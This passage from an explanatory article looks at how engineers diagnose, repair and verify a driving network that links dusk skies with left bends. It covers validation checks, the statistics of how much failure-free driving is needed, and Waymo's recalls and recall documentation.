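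Recolouring existing clips is cheaper than recording new ones. If the engineers give a dusk sky to 2,000 randomly chosen clips from other times of day, the odds of a left bend are only 1.6 times as high under a dusk sky as under other skies, compared with 12 times before. But if the network can tell a recoloured sky from a real one, it can still learn to link real dusk skies with left bends. In the robot-arm experiment by Xing and colleagues, artificial images helped less than new recordings. Cropping out the sky would be simpler than recolouring it, but dusk light also colours the road, so the network could still detect dusk.

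### Better data or a better architecture

The argument for better data is that when two cues, such as a dusk sky and a visible bend, predict the label equally well, the recordings don't show which one the network should use. A different arrangement of layers may make one cue easier to learn, but only recordings in which the cues predict different labels show which one is right. Such recordings helped Xing and colleagues' robot arm, and choosing the training data more carefully nearly doubled the successes of the book-pulling robot in *CUPID*. Nguyen and colleagues raised their driving score by 11.6 points by changing only the program that produced the training drives.

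The argument for better architecture is that more data can't restore information the network throws away. Jaeger and colleagues designed a decoder to keep such information, and TransFuser completed more of its routes with it when trained on the same data. Nguyen and colleagues also gained 6.6 points by changing where the target point entered the network. They gained more from the data, but they made the changes one after the other, and the order may have affected the size of each gain.

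The two kinds of repair can also depend on each other. Extra images from a shifted camera didn't help TransFuser complete more of its routes when it steered by plain commands. With target points and the new decoder, the same kind of images cut collisions with fixed objects by about four fifths. The two results use different measures, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that more data helps only when the network can use it. Designs meant to suppress shortcuts, such as *CausalVAD*, have had limited success so far.

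To help choose a repair, engineers can train the network on a few hundred correctly labeled scenes of the kind where it fails. If it can't reproduce even those labels, it probably lacks information or capacity, and more data won't help. If it can, they should look at the data first. The test isn't conclusive, because a network can also reproduce labels through a shortcut, as TransFuser did by steering toward its target points.

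For the invented car, the evidence favours repairing the data. The current and older models have the same architecture, the new training code had little effect, and removing the coincidence eliminated most of the drift.

### Why a constant correction hides the fault

A team in a hurry might skip retraining and subtract the average offset. The invented car averaged 0.06 metres to the left over its 120 drives, so the team moves every planned path 0.06 metres to the right:

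| Drives | Number | Offset before (m) | Offset after (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk | 30 | 0.21 left | 0.15 left |
| Other times | 90 | 0.01 left | 0.05 right |
| All | 120 | 0.06 left | 0.00 |

Most of the drift remains on the dusk drives, and on the other 90 drives the car, which was almost centred before, now runs 5 centimetres to the right. These errors cancel in the overall average, which is now exactly zero, so a team that watches only this number will think it has repaired the car.

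The average is zero only while a quarter of the drives are at dusk. In a month like November, when 40% are, it would be 0.03 metres to the left. In June, with no commutes at dusk, it would be 0.05 metres to the right, and the owner might report what seems to be a new fault.

A correction that applies only at dusk is better but still wrong. In the earlier search, the model's leftward error at dusk was 0.0018 per metre where the view was short and 0.0006 elsewhere. At the assumed correction strength, the car would settle 36 centimetres to the left on a long stretch with a short view and 12 centimetres to the left on a long stretch elsewhere. Subtracting the dusk average of 20 centimetres would leave the car 16 centimetres to the left where the view is short and 8 centimetres to the right elsewhere.

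A constant correction is the right repair for a constant fault, such as a steering sensor whose zero is off by 0.1 degrees. Before applying it, engineers should check that the offset is about the same in every condition they can separate.

### Five checks, from the failing scenes to the fleet

Engineers should run the cheapest and safest checks first. They should write down what counts as passing before they see any results, and test the exact model they plan to release.

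The engineers first test the repaired model on the original failing scenes. In the rebuilt dusk scenes, the invented car's repaired model settles 0.03 metres to the left, compared with 0.21 for the old one. The engineers kept these scenes out of the new training data because a model can memorise particular recordings and pass the test while still having the fault.

The engineers then test the model on altered versions of the same scenes. They recolour the dusk sky in shades that the training data doesn't contain, put a dusk sky over midday recordings and choose stretches of road with a shorter view. Changing the sky should now hardly affect the steering. They also test left bends at dusk, because a repair that weakens the link between dusk and left bends could make the car turn too little on a real left bend.

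The third check is for new faults in unrelated driving. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows why this is necessary. Waymo's system had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The system then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Because the feature was not new, a team that tested only the changed prediction software could easily have missed the fault.

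The total number of failures can fall even when a repair introduces new ones. Suppose the old model fails 50 of 1,000 test scenes and the new one fails 48. The new model may have solved 22 of the old failures and added 20 others. Engineers should examine those 20 scenes individually and rerun them with different random choices in the simulator to see which failures persist.

In the fourth check, the new model runs in real cars alongside the old one, receiving the same images but not steering. On a straight road at dusk, the old model holds the car 0.21 metres left of its path and outputs zero curvature. The repaired model outputs a curvature of about 0.00085 per metre to the right, which would steer the car back towards its path. An engineer who compared only the two outputs could mistake this correction for a new drift to the right. Like any open-loop test, this check also can't show how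 the new model recovers from its own errors.

The last check is a staged release, in which a few cars receive the new model first and the rest follow in steps. Engineers should randomly choose some cars to keep the old model for comparison. Without this comparison, a useless repair released in January could look successful by spring because fewer commutes take place at dusk then.

A small first stage can miss a rare fault. Waymo deployed the August release broadly in mid-September 2025, and the first known school-bus case occurred on 22 September. The company released its correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations related to the fault by 14 November.

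### How far a repaired car has to drive

The staged release raises the question of how much driving without a failure is enough. Suppose that cars with the old model left their lane at dusk once in 2,000 kilometres on average. If nothing has changed, and departures happen independently of each other, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is

e^(−d / 2000)

If the car still left its lane once every 2,000 kilometres at dusk, on average, its chance of driving d kilometres without a departure would fall to 5% when d is 2,000 × ln 20, or about 6,000 kilometres. After 6,000 kilometres of dusk driving without a departure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. Midday kilometres don't count, because the car hardly drifted at midday even before the repair. If one departure occurs, the total distance has to reach about 9,500 kilometres without a second for the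 same confidence.

The result doesn't show how far the rate has fallen. Showing that it is below a tenth of the old rate would take about 60,000 kilometres without a departure. Even a good repair that cuts the rate to one departure in 20,000 kilometres has a 26% chance of failing the shorter test by having at least one departure in the first 6,000.

The calculation also treats the old rate as known. If that rate comes from only three departures in 6,000 kilometres, the evidence is much weaker. If the repair changed nothing and the car drove equal distances before and after it, each departure would be equally likely to fall in either period, so all three would fall before the repair one time in eight. With five departures, all would fall before the repair only one time in 32. At the assumed rate, collecting five takes about 10,000 kilometres with the old model, followed by the same distance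 with the new one.

One owner making twelve dusk drives a month, each about 17 kilometres, covers about 200 kilometres a month and would need two and a half years to reach the 6,000 kilometres. A hundred such cars could cover the distance in nine days, though perhaps all in similar weather. Engineers can check the signed offset much sooner, because sixteen dusk drives, or about 270 kilometres, would show a fall from 0.21 to 0.03 metres at more than three standard errors. They need both measures, because a car can be well centred on average and still occasionally leave its lane.

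### Waymo's closed-lane recalls

The calculation is even less reliable when failures come in clusters, as several did in Waymo's 2026 recalls. The cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction, so the recalls concern lane choice rather than steering drift, but they are a recent public record of repairs that didn't hold.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

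The update began on 16 June and reached every driverless car by 29 June. It helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and slowed a car when the car detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a later recall notice that lists at least eight new cases between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo made another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three of its cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones.

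California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It noted that the latest incidents came after corrective actions for the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, covering over 4,400 cars according to Wilkins. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on the remedy on 20 November.

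One date is uncertain. A department spokesperson said the incident with three cars in a construction zone happened on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. If this was the incident in the recall notice, it came before the 6 November update and isn't evidence against that update. Either way, the October cases came after the June update.

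The June update therefore didn't end the problem, but the public record doesn't show why. Waymo had named two faults, failing to recognize construction zones and giving other hazards too much priority, and one or both may have remained. Some of the autumn cases involved sixth-generation cars, whereas the June recall covered the fifth generation. None of these accounts gives the distance driven on freeways, so we can't tell whether the rate per mile fell.

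The thirteen spring cases fell on three days. A single closure can affect every car that passes it, so the cases are not independent, and engineers should count separate sites or nights instead of cars. By that count, Waymo had about three events before its June update. After the return to freeways, more than three months passed before the first of the eight cases in the later notice. With so few earlier events, even a summer without failures would have been weak evidence that the problem was fixed.

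NHTSA has also begun investigating whether Waymo's 2025 school-bus update was adequate, because most of the reported violations came after the company had finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

A repeated failure may have a different cause from the original one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin on 12 January, in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The symptom was the same as before the update, but a person's mistake had led to it. When drift returns after a repair, engineers should repeat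 the diagnosis before they blame the repair.

### What manufacturers have to document about causes

A US recall report has to describe the defect, the events that led the manufacturer to recognize it, and the remedy. When Waymo recalled cars in May 2026 because they might not stop for flooded roads, it had only an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps. NHTSA told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report, citing 49 CFR 573.6, the federal rule that requires this.

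Reports can contain much less about causes. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause, but it is empty in the published reports on Waymo's June freeway recall and its school-bus recall, and Waymo gave its explanations in the description of the defect. For the school buses, it traced the behaviour to a particular release and change. For the freeways, it wrote that the cars were giving other hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognize the zone, which leaves open which fault caused which case. Waymo used that wording in both the first version, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, and the amended version of 2 July. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on the flooded roads, the description of the defect states only that a car may slow but not stop. A similar description of the invented car's fault might read "may steer left of its path at dusk", with nothing about the training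 data.

International standards deal with causes more directly, although US law does not require manufacturers to follow them. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. Developers who follow it identify triggering conditions, the circumstances that bring out such a weakness. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies safety engineering to AI components in road vehicles. It covers the quality and completeness of training data, and the evidence developers use to argue that a component is safe.

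For the invented car, engineers following these standards would record the dusk sky as the triggering condition and the anticlockwise evening drives as the source of the weakness. As evidence, they could include the replays with a recoloured sky, the offsets of the models trained without the suspect clips, and the offsets of the control group. If they also archive the failing scenes, they can test every later release on them.
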